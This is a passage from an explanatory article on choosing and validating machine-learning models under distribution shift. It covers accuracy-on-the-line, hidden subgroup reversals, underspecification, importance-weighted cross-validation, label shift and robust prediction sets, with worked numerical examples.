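| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A later re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | A later re-creation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
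| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually did worse on the outside data, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10, varying a model's settings, the length of training or the number of training images changed its scores on both familiar and outside data, but the linear relationship between them stayed the same.

The line is straight only on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$, is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Raw accuracies can't exceed 100%, which bends any relation between them near the top, and the probit removes that limit. The line is then

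$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.7, a model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar data gets 75.8% elsewhere, and one with 97.7% gets 91.9%. The first loses 8.3 points and the second loses 5.8, so the better model stays ahead. If every model lies exactly on a line with a positive slope, the model with the best score on familiar data is also the best in the new place, and the developer can choose it without any data from there.

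*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each drawn from several sources. Plain training to minimise average error, when carefully implemented, matched the best results of methods designed to work on unfamiliar data.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why a line appears. Suppose there are two equally common classes, with inputs normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$, and a linear classifier with weights $\theta$. In the new place, the class centre moves to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. The accuracy on familiar data is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$, and substituting the new centre and spread gives

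$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is the line. The second is close to zero when there are many input features, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given $\theta$. But this holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. If the models rely on a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays and the new hospital does not, the second term is large and differs from model to model.

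### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found some shifts in which accuracy on familiar data had no clear linear relationship with accuracy on outside data. The most striking was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model looks for tumours. The outside images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that prepares and scans its slides differently. At this new hospital, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

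In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the two scores can be inversely related on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did slightly worse at the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they trained about 24,000 more last layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. In some networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones, then fell.

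Earlier studies could easily miss this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues pooled their ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the plot showed a vertical band instead of falling lines. Studies that tune every model for the highest accuracy on familiar data have the same problem, because they discard the models that would show the trade-off. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators found no correlation after tuning every method to 98–99% accuracy on familiar data.

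Teney and colleagues tried five other datasets and found some inverse relation on four. It was clear on Waterbirds and when models sorted scientific abstracts from a later period by subject. On online comments, it was pronounced for fully retrained models but minimal when only the last layer was retrained. On school yearbook portraits, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models. There was almost no inverse relation on hospital readmission data. Waterbirds and the online comments are weaker evidence about new places because performance elsewhere on both is usually measured by worst-group accuracy, which is already known to conflict with average accuracy.

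Teney and colleagues do not claim to know how common such reversals are. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is avoidable, because methods that build in more knowledge of the task beat the researchers' best models on both measures. The researchers advise tracking several measures, including accuracy on more than one source of data.

### Benchmarks that keep the shortcut

Relying on a spurious correlation should hurt a model outside the source data, so it is puzzling that models with higher accuracy on the source data so often have higher accuracy elsewhere too. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks. Suppose a model learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them. If the outside photographs also show cows on grass, the shortcut still works, and the model that uses it most may score best on both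 sets. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to recognise cows or grass.

The paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a spurious correlation, and proves that under those conditions there should be no strong positive line. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, identifies one such condition, which is that the spurious link must reverse outside the source data or become much weaker there relative to the noise. Most of the leading benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues examined still show the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that they advise preferring benchmarks without the line and not averaging results across datasets.

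The argument is a sound criticism of tests for shortcuts, because a line on such a benchmark is no evidence that shortcuts are harmless in general. But the absence of a line doesn't show that a shortcut has reversed, since a line can also disappear for other reasons. For example, random noise reverses no shortcut, yet R² fell to 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added it to the CIFAR-10 test images. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² was 0.93.

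The criticism also leaves open how well a model will work at a new hospital. If the hospital uses the same equipment and treats similar patients, a shortcut may work there too, and choosing by the ordinary score will give a good model. The developer has to judge whether the shortcut is likely to keep working there.

### A search for hidden reversals

Even when models that score better on familiar data also score better on an outside dataset overall, they may score worse on a large group of cases within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. As with hidden stratification, an average hides the failure, but OODSelect compares many models instead of examining the errors of one.

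1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out source data.
2. Run every model on every outside example and record whether it is right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Divide the models at random, using 60% for the search, 20% for choosing its settings and 20% for the final result.
4. Fix a subset size *S*. Give each outside example *j* a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

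$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

5. Measure the correlation on the selected examples again, using only the models kept for the final result.

The first term in step 4 is the correlation, across models, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. A correlation of −0.3 or below counts as a reversal.

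The largest reversal was on chest X-rays. The models were trained on four public collections to detect any abnormality in an image, and the outside set was 71,433 images from a fifth collection. The correlation was 0.86 over the full outside set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. The paper's detailed results give a weaker −0.46 for a subset of that size, and the table uses those results throughout. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

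| Outside data | Models | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, full set and subset | Rank correlation, full set and subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85, −0.46 | 0.84, −0.32 |
| Online comments | 710 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98, −0.96 | 0.90, −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80, −0.62 | 0.48, 0.28 |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 4,200 | 800 (30%) | 0.95, −0.33 | 0.61, −0.43 |
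| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99, −0.54 | 0.81, −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 2,980 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89, −0.40 | 0.60, −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 250 (6%) | 0.81, −0.30 | 0.67, 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions. This holds for most rows, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and hospital 5, so a few unusual models probably produce the reversal there. These two cases are weak evidence of a reversal, because someone choosing a model cares about the order. The result for the sketches is also less than two standard errors from zero.

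A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy anyone loses. Suppose a weaker model is right on 80% of the subset and 40% of the remaining X-rays, while a stronger one is right on 78% and 80%. With 77% of images in the subset, overall accuracy rises from 70.8% to 78.5%, although it falls by two points for most patients. Many hospitals would accept this, unless the additional errors in the subset were missed cancers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, goes further in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), saying that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But with a correlation of −0.3 or −0.5, the best model on familiar data could still do reasonably well on the subset.

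Salaudeen and colleagues also found no reversal in vision-language models (the same type as CLIP), which they used without further training on the task. On the selected examples, these models' correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This does not prove that such models avoid shortcuts. They had not been trained specifically on the source data, so both sets may have been equally unfamiliar to them. Alternatively, they may have seen both, since many of the datasets are public.

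### Would any search find a reversal?

Several comparisons count against the possibility that the search, with 71,433 images to choose from, simply collected those that weak models happened to get right and strong models happened to get wrong. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays kept a correlation of 0.84, so taking a subset does not in itself reverse the correlation. Small subsets of the most-misclassified images generally gave correlations near zero, partly because every model fails on the hardest ones. But on X-rays the correlation for these images reached −0.44 at one subset size, so the reversal is not entirely unrelated to how difficult the images are.

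The best evidence that the reversals were not due to chance is that they persisted in the held-out models, which were not used in the search. One model's chance successes would not help predict another model's results. The reversals also persisted, with a different strength, when the search used some families of network and the final result used others. The models therefore share a pattern of error, as one would expect if they had all learned similar shortcuts from the same source data.

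However, the final result used the same X-rays that the search had chosen, so the images were not held out. The result shows that new models behave the same way on old images, but not that 77% of the next 10,000 patients would fall into such a group. To test that, researchers would need a rule for recognising members of the group that they could apply to new images.

Such a rule requires the subset to have something in common, and there is little evidence that it does here. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance, so the search is fairly consistent. In the X-ray subset, the proportions of men and women, of racial groups and of patients with medical devices differed significantly from those in the full set. The clearest clinical difference was in a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, which rose from 61% to 68%, too small a change to identify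 the group. The share of X-rays with no finding hardly changed (38% and 39%), so the search did not just pick one class.

Salaudeen and colleagues also used language and vision models to describe the subsets of ordinary pictures. The descriptions included "extreme weather conditions" for a set of sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for photographs of everyday objects and animals. The researchers call this method inconsistent and note that people may be unable to perceive some of the features that models use. The preprint said that the positive line is often an artefact of averaging, but the published abstract says only that it can be, which fits the evidence better.

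OODSelect is more useful for examining benchmarks than for choosing a model, because it needs labelled outside data, and a developer who has that data can score the candidate models on it directly.

### Equal scores, different models

Unlike the comparisons so far, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines models whose validation scores are practically equal. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Developers can't use the score to choose between these models, so which one they get depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

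Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast infection spreads and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine this difference but not the two values behind it. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, $\beta$ = 0.3 with *D* = 10 fits exactly as well as $\beta$ = 0.7 with *D* = 2. In the standard epidemic model, the first pair implies that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 4.5%. Holding back some of the early data for validation would not help choose between them, because both pairs predict those cases equally well.

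The same thing happens with genetic data. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so researchers usually keep one from each cluster, and it hardly matters for prediction which one they keep. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure from data on mostly British people, each with a different choice of variants. The models did about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied much more on people classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

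D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies all scored close to 75.9% accuracy, with a spread of about 0.1 points. The team then used stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary validation score does not cover. Some compare subgroups, some use data from a different source, and some alter a single input to see whether the prediction changes when it should not. Models with near-equal validation scores gave different results on these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language and clinical risk prediction.

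Underspecification differs from the trade-off that Teney and colleagues describe. In that trade-off, if a shortcut improves the validation score, a model without it must score worse, so every well-trained model will tend to share the fault. With underspecification, a good model may be among those with the top score, and choosing it need not reduce accuracy on familiar data. But the developer needs a further test to find it, because more cross-validation on the source data will only confirm that the candidates score equally well there.

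These results are compatible with Miller and colleagues' lines, which cover models ranging from poor to excellent. The final choice is usually among a few good models with similar scores, where a line helps least. Suppose outside accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, and R² is 0.984, as for the satellite images. The scatter around the line is then 0.5 × √0.016 = 0.063, or about two percentage points for a model that is 70% accurate. This can easily outweigh a half-point difference between two finalists in validation. The ordinary score is therefore useful for discarding weak models, but not for choosing between close finalists when the model will be used on unfamiliar data.

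### Gaps between groups

A developer may also want to know whether a model that is about equally accurate for two groups at one hospital will be so at another. Accuracy on the line is not enough to answer this. The satellite result is encouraging because the outside measure, accuracy in the worst region, rose with accuracy on familiar data. But the gap between groups is a difference between two accuracies, and it can change even when the average is as expected. Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size.

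| | Familiar hospital: group 1, group 2 | Average | Gap | New hospital: group 1, group 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92%, 88% | 90% | 4 points | 88%, 74% | 81% | 14 points |
| Model B | 90%, 82% | 86% | 8 points | 80%, 76% | 78% | 4 points |

Model A has the higher average at both hospitals, but it has the smaller gap between groups at the familiar hospital and the larger one at the new hospital. This could happen if A relies on a feature that works for both groups at the first hospital but only for group 1 at the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that underspecification affects fairness as well as accuracy, so two training runs with the same average score may produce different gaps. A developer who retrains a model for a new site therefore has to measure the gaps again.

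## Can cross-validation be corrected for a known shift?

A developer who knows how the target population differs from the source data can often correct the validation score without collecting new outcomes. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model trained elsewhere and can supply its patients' records, but not yet their outcomes. The records show which kinds of patient are more common at the hospital, and the developer can give patients of those kinds in the source data more weight when averaging the validation losses.

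### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, worked out this correction. Let *p(x)* be the density of inputs in the source data, *q(x)* their density in the target population, and *r(x)* the model's expected loss on cases with input *x*. The expected loss in the target population is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\ell\big(f(X),Y\big)=\int r(x)\,q(x)\,dx=\int r(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(X)\,\ell\big(f(X),Y\big)\big]$$

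The middle step multiplies and divides by *p(x)*. The ratio *w(x)* = *q(x)*/*p(x)* is the importance weight, which tells how much more common a case is in the target population than in the source data. The right-hand side is an average over source data, which the developer has. Importance-weighted cross-validation therefore multiplies each held-out loss by its weight before averaging:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{IW}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell\big(\hat f^{(-k(i))}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

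The derivation needs two conditions. First, the relation of outcome to input must be the same in both populations, so that *r(x)* is the same too. Second, every kind of target case must also occur in the source data, because otherwise *p(x)* is zero and the weight is undefined. A missing kind of case adds nothing to the average, so the estimate leaves out the model's loss on it, and the omission does not show in the result.

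Sugiyama and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out version gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss of a model trained on one case fewer. The proof makes no assumption about the loss, the type of model or the training method. A developer can therefore replace ℓ with the real cost *C* and correct for both the shift and the way errors are weighted.

In the earlier example of two models, group 2 made up 10% of the source data and 50% of the target population. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for group 1 and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group 2.

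| | Group 1's part | Group 2's part | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 × 0.56 × 4% = 2% | 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 20% | 22% |
| Model B | 0.9 × 0.56 × 7% = 3.5% | 0.1 × 5 × 15% = 7.5% | 11% |

These are the models' error rates in use. B was 0.2 points behind on the ordinary score and is now 11 points ahead.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem in which they fitted a straight line to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs on 2. They used validation to choose how strongly to weight the training cases. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 when they chose by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version. The best possible choice gave 0.069.

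The gains on real data were much smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 datasets from five people operating a brain-computer interface, a device that turns electrical signals from the scalp into commands. These signals drift between sessions. Weighted cross-validation chose a better setting than ordinary cross-validation on three datasets and never chose a worse one. On those three, it lowered the error rate by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, or about one trial in 112.

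### The cost in sample size

Weighting makes the score noisier because a few cases now count for a great deal. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 900 cases from group 1 and 100 from group 2, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778. The effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778 = 360, so the 1,000 source cases provide about as much information as 360 cases from the target population.

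The figure is exact if losses vary equally in both groups. Model A makes most of its errors in group 2, where cases are few, so its estimate is only as precise as one from about 280 target cases. The estimate's standard error is 2.5 percentage points, still small enough to tell 22% from 11%.

The effective sample size falls much further when many inputs shift at once. Suppose each input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0.3 higher in the target population. With *d* independent inputs, the effective sample size is about $n\,e^{-0.09d}$. A validation set of 1,000 cases therefore has an effective size of 914 with one input, 407 with ten and 11 with fifty. Although each input shifts only slightly, hardly any source case resembles a typical target case in all fifty.

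Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, avoid weights for this reason. Their method fits a model to the source data and uses it to generate artificial outcomes for both the source inputs and the unlabelled target inputs. It refits the model to the artificial source outcomes, scores it on the artificial target outcomes, and averages the scores over many rounds. In simulations with 50 inputs and 100 training cases, it estimated the target error better than ordinary cross-validation, which became much less accurate as the shift grew. However, the method relies on a stronger assumption, that the model has the right form, and can't detect when this is false because the fitted model generates the outcomes.

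### Estimating the weights

A developer rarely knows *p(x)* and *q(x)*, and estimating both densities is hard when there are many input variables. A classifier can estimate their ratio directly.

1. Pool the source inputs with unlabelled inputs from the target population, and mark where each came from.
2. Train a classifier to predict the probability *c(x)* that a case with input *x* came from the target population.
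3. Convert that probability into a weight, where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target cases:

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\times\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

With 1,000 cases from each population, the pool contains 100 source cases and 500 target cases from group 2. A good classifier gives each of these cases a probability of 500/600, or 83.3%, of coming from the target population, and the formula returns the correct weight of 5.

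Small errors in the classifier can become large errors in the weights. A probability of 95% gives a weight of 19, and one of 99% gives a weight of 99. The resulting error in the comparison of two models is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(\hat w-w)(\ell_A-\ell_B)\big]$$

A wrong weight therefore doesn't affect the choice between two models on cases where both have the same loss. The choice can also be right even when wrong weights make the error estimates inaccurate. If the classifier gave group 2 a weight of 4 instead of 5, model A's estimated error would be 18% instead of 22%, but model B would still have the lower estimated error, as it would for any weight above 0.6.

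*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured the harm from using estimated weights. One of its methods predicts an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. It weights past errors by their similarity to the target cases, and gives no interval when too few past cases resemble the new one. On six datasets with known weights, it gave no interval for 28% of cases using the exact weights and 26% using weights from a classifier, so estimation error was not the main reason for the missing intervals.

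The method declined more cases when the effective sample size was small. It declined 54% on a dataset where the effective sample size was 12 and 76% where it was 7, but at most 1% wherever it was above 120. These datasets have 4 to 14 inputs, and a classifier may estimate weights much less accurately for images or text.

### When outcome rates change

Weighting by inputs gives the wrong answer under label shift, for instance when an epidemic makes an illness more common without changing its symptoms. Weighting by inputs relies on the risk for a given input staying the same, and label shift changes that risk. In the earlier net-benefit example, where 10% of people were ill, 37.5% of those model B flagged were ill. If 40% of people were ill, 78% of those flagged would be ill.

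Sugiyama and colleagues point out that the correction still works if the weight depends on the outcome instead. Each case gets the weight *Q(y)*/*P(y)*, the ratio of its outcome's frequency in the two populations. If illness rises from 10% to 40%, ill people get a weight of 4 and healthy people 0.67. For accuracy, this amounts to

$$\text{accuracy}=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+\text{specificity}\times(1-\pi)$$

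where $\pi$ is the share of ill people in the target population. In the same example, model A had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97.8%, and model B had 90% and 83.3%.

| Share of people ill | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 84% |
| 32.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 86% |

The developer can estimate $\pi$ without any outcomes from the target population. If A flags 253 of 1,000 new people, then 25.3% = 60% × $\pi$ + 2.2% × (1 − $\pi$), so $\pi$ is 40%. B is now the more accurate model.

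Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) turned this idea into a selection method in *Transductive Model Selection Under Prior Probability Shift*. They train many classifiers once and keep them all. For each new batch of unlabelled cases, they estimate the outcome rates, predict every classifier's accuracy on that batch and use the one predicted to be most accurate. Their estimate of the rates is more elaborate than the calculation above, but it depends on the same assumption.

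Tests of the new method used public datasets, with 1,000 batches of 100 cases drawn from each and outcome rates chosen at random. Its accuracy averaged 77.1%, compared with 74.5% when ordinary validation chose one classifier for all batches. The two methods did about equally well when the rates had barely changed, but the new method did better when the change was larger.

One of the largest gains was on a set of German credit records, where average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.9%. The accuracy of the classifier that ordinary validation chose had a standard deviation of 29 points across batches. A classifier that gave everyone the same answer would score about the same, because its accuracy in each batch would equal the share of people for whom that answer was correct. The new method did worse than ordinary validation on some datasets, including one of phishing websites (74.3%, against 80.6%).

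These results come from favourable conditions. Volpi and colleagues built the batches by resampling cases within each class, so the assumption held exactly. They also made extreme outcome rates as likely as moderate ones. In a real epidemic, people with mild symptoms may also start coming in for tests, and then the ill no longer look the same as before.

### Splitting a drop into kinds of shift

With some labelled cases from the target population, a developer can check which kind of shift caused a drop in performance. For example, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people are employed. Its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland.

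Their method compares the two states only on the kinds of people common in both. It defines a shared population *S* with density

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is small wherever either state has few such people. A classifier that tells source from target supplies the weights needed to imitate *S* with data from either state. Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input *x* in the source and the target. The rise in loss is then

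$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S}[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[r_P]}_{\text{more hard cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S}[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_{S}[r_Q]}_{\text{cases rare in the source}}$$

For model A in the two-group example, *S* is 79% group 1 and 21% group 2, and A's error on it is 11.4%. Of the 14.4-point rise in error from 7.6% to 22%, 3.8 points therefore come from hard cases becoming more common, 10.6 points come from cases that are rare in the source data, and none come from a changed relation.

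Cai and colleagues suggest a remedy for each part. If hard cases have become more common, reweighting the source data may be enough. If the relation has changed, the developer may need new labels from the target population or additional inputs. If the drop in performance comes from rare cases, the developer should collect more of them. The first and third parts both involve the mix of cases, and the boundary between them depends on how one defines *S*, so the reliable distinction is between a changed mix and a changed relation.

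### Splits that imitate the shift

Weighting requires a description of the target population. A developer without one can still arrange the folds to match how the model will be used. For example, the developer can hold out whole hospitals if the model is meant for new hospitals, or train on earlier years and validate on a later one if it is meant for next year.

Random folds can underestimate error even when the population hasn't changed. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines, each recorded over many flights. They used held-out data to set the width of their 95% intervals, holding out individual records in one version and whole engines in the other. On new engines, the intervals contained the true value 90% of the time when set with held-out records and 96% when set with held-out engines. Random splitting made the errors look too small because a record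 is easier to predict when other records from the same engine are in the training data.

In *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) train detectors to recognise faults in power networks and in the cooling and ventilation of buildings, including types of fault absent from the training data. In each round of cross-validation, they leave one known fault type out of training to stand in for an unknown one, and use part of the remaining data to check performance on familiar faults. They report that choosing settings this way substantially improved the detection of unseen faults in all three of their case studies.

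A held-out group or period helps only if it differs from the training data in the way the target population will. Lawal and colleagues calibrated a low-cost air-quality sensor on data from March to November and used it over the winter. The 95% intervals from one method, a Gaussian process, contained the true value at least 93% of the time on held-out hours from the earlier months, but only 69% to 74% of the time in each month from December to March. Holding out October and November would still have left winter weather out of the validation set.

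Researchers who map forests, soils or species disagree about whether holding out whole regions makes models look worse than they are. Supporters of the practice argue that nearby places resemble each other, so random folds let a model score well by copying values from nearby sites. Critics reply that many points on a finished map are also close to measured sites, so a test that removes every nearby site exaggerates the error.

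Random folds and held-out regions can each give the right error estimate, depending on how far from the measured plots the model must predict. Suppose a forest map's error is 10% at one kilometre from the nearest measured plot, 20% at ten kilometres and 40% at a hundred. If the plots lie in tight clusters, random folds test the model at about one kilometre and give an estimate of 10%, while holding out regions tests it at about a hundred and gives 40%. If most of the map lies about ten kilometres from a plot, its real error is about 20%. The developer should choose folds in which test plots are as far from training plots as the mapped places are from measured plots. If the plots are a random sample of the mapped area, ordinary cross-validation already estimates the map's average error well, however similar neighbouring places are.

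### Choosing models by leaving out a source

In a large comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched specialised methods. They also tested whether holding out a whole source leads to better choices of settings. For each algorithm, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, selected one by each of three rules, and measured the accuracy of each selection on a source not used in training. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

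| Select the model with the best accuracy on | Assumption | Ordinary training, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training sources | The new source resembles the training sources | 67.0% |
| Each training source in turn, left out of training | All sources are draws from one wider population of sources | 63.8% |
| Held-out data from the new source | Labels from the new source are available | 68.9% |

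No specialised algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Leaving out a source gave worse results than pooling the sources, even though it imitates the shift more closely.

Most of that difference comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label varies from source to source. Ordinary training scored 52.0% there with pooled validation and 34.2% with a source left out for validation. The dataset has only three sources, so once one is used for testing and another for validation, the model trains on a single source. Without this dataset, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. The study is weak evidence against holding out sources in general, but it shows that the approach is unreliable with very few of them.

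The third rule uses information that developers normally lack, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat it as a reference point. Its lead of about two points suggests that better selection could still improve results. They argue that a method for unfamiliar data is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings, because that choice also relies on an assumption about the new source.

### Guarding against a range of shifts

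A developer who expects a shift but doesn't know its direction can choose a model by its worst-group accuracy, which guards against any mix of named groups. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that guards against every shift up to a certain size, without naming groups. The method leaves the model unchanged and enlarges its prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to include the right one with a stated probability, such as 95%.

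They measure the size of a shift by how far the importance weights stray from 1. One version is

$$\rho=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

Here the weights compare inputs and outcomes together, so the range includes small changes in the relation between them. If the sets contain the right answer for a share $\beta$ of source cases, the lowest share under any shift of size $\rho$ or less is

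$$\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

To guarantee 95% coverage for shifts up to $\rho$ = 0.01, the sets must cover 97.3% of source cases. In the two-group example, going from a 90/10 mix to an equal one is a shift of $\rho$ = 0.89. To guarantee 95% coverage for every shift up to that size, the sets must cover 99.87% of source cases, which means missing at most one in 1,000 validation cases.

The same formula limits how far an error rate can rise. For shifts up to $\rho$ = 0.89, model A's 7.6% could become 43%, and model B's 7.8% could become 44%. Both limits are far above the true figures of 22% and 11%, and A still looks slightly better even though B has the lower true error. For a fixed range of shifts, the limit depends only on a model's ordinary error rate, so it ranks models in the same order as that rate. The limit is useful for judging how far to trust a chosen model, but it can't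 correct a choice made on accuracy.

Cauchois and colleagues choose the range from the variation already present in the validation data:

1. Pick a direction in which the inputs vary, for instance towards older patients. The direction can be random, or a regression can find the one along which the model's losses rise most.
2. Look at regions along that direction that contain at least a set share of the cases, such as a third, and find the one where the prediction sets do worst.
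3. Enlarge the sets until they reach 95% even there. With random directions, this must hold for nearly all of those tried.
4. Calculate the $\rho$ that corresponds to sets of this size.

The procedure is based on the idea that future data may differ from present data as much as parts of the present data differ from each other. Cauchois and colleagues call it a heuristic. Requiring each region to contain at least a third of the data also dilutes small groups. In the two-group example, any region that large would have to include many people from group 1.

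The method was tested on later re-creations of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary prediction sets designed to contain the right answer 95% of the time did so 88% of the time on the new CIFAR-10 images, and those designed for 90% did so 80% of the time on the new ImageNet images. The robust sets contained the right answer more often on both and were not much larger.

### Do tuning gains survive a growing shift?

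Most developers tune their models on source data without any correction. Lawal and colleagues tested how long the benefit of this tuning lasts as the shift grows, using seven engineering datasets and three degrees of shift. The mildest is a random split. In the next, the target cases are skewed towards one end of a physical variable's range, such as temperature, but overlap with the source data. In the most severe, the target mostly lies beyond the source data, as with ships faster than any in the records, though one dataset instead involves a new engine fault and another a change of season.

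They tuned eight methods for predicting intervals, repeating each search with five random seeds. The score rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true value. They then compared each method's improvement over its default settings in validation with its improvement on the target cases.

| | Random split | Overlapping shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between validation gain and target gain | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
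| Tuned settings beat the defaults | 59% of cases | 58% | 49% |

Even without importance weights, tuning helped as much under an overlapping shift as under no shift. Under a severe shift, it did no better than chance. Despite the near-zero correlation, tuning had large effects in both directions. For one method, it replaced the function that controls how predictions behave far from the data, which made the score 419% worse on the ship dataset and 60% better on a dataset about heating buildings.

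The 280 comparisons behind each correlation come from only seven datasets, so the exact figures could easily differ on others. The correlation is also modest for a random split, where validation should work best. But the contrast fits the theory, since source data provide a search with no information about a region they do not contain.

### Faults that remain after correction

Importance weighting replaces *P* with *Q* in the validation score but keeps the recorded outcome *Y*. If a developer reweighted the health-cost records to match another hospital's patients, the score would show how well the tool predicts costs there, but cost would still be a poor measure of need.

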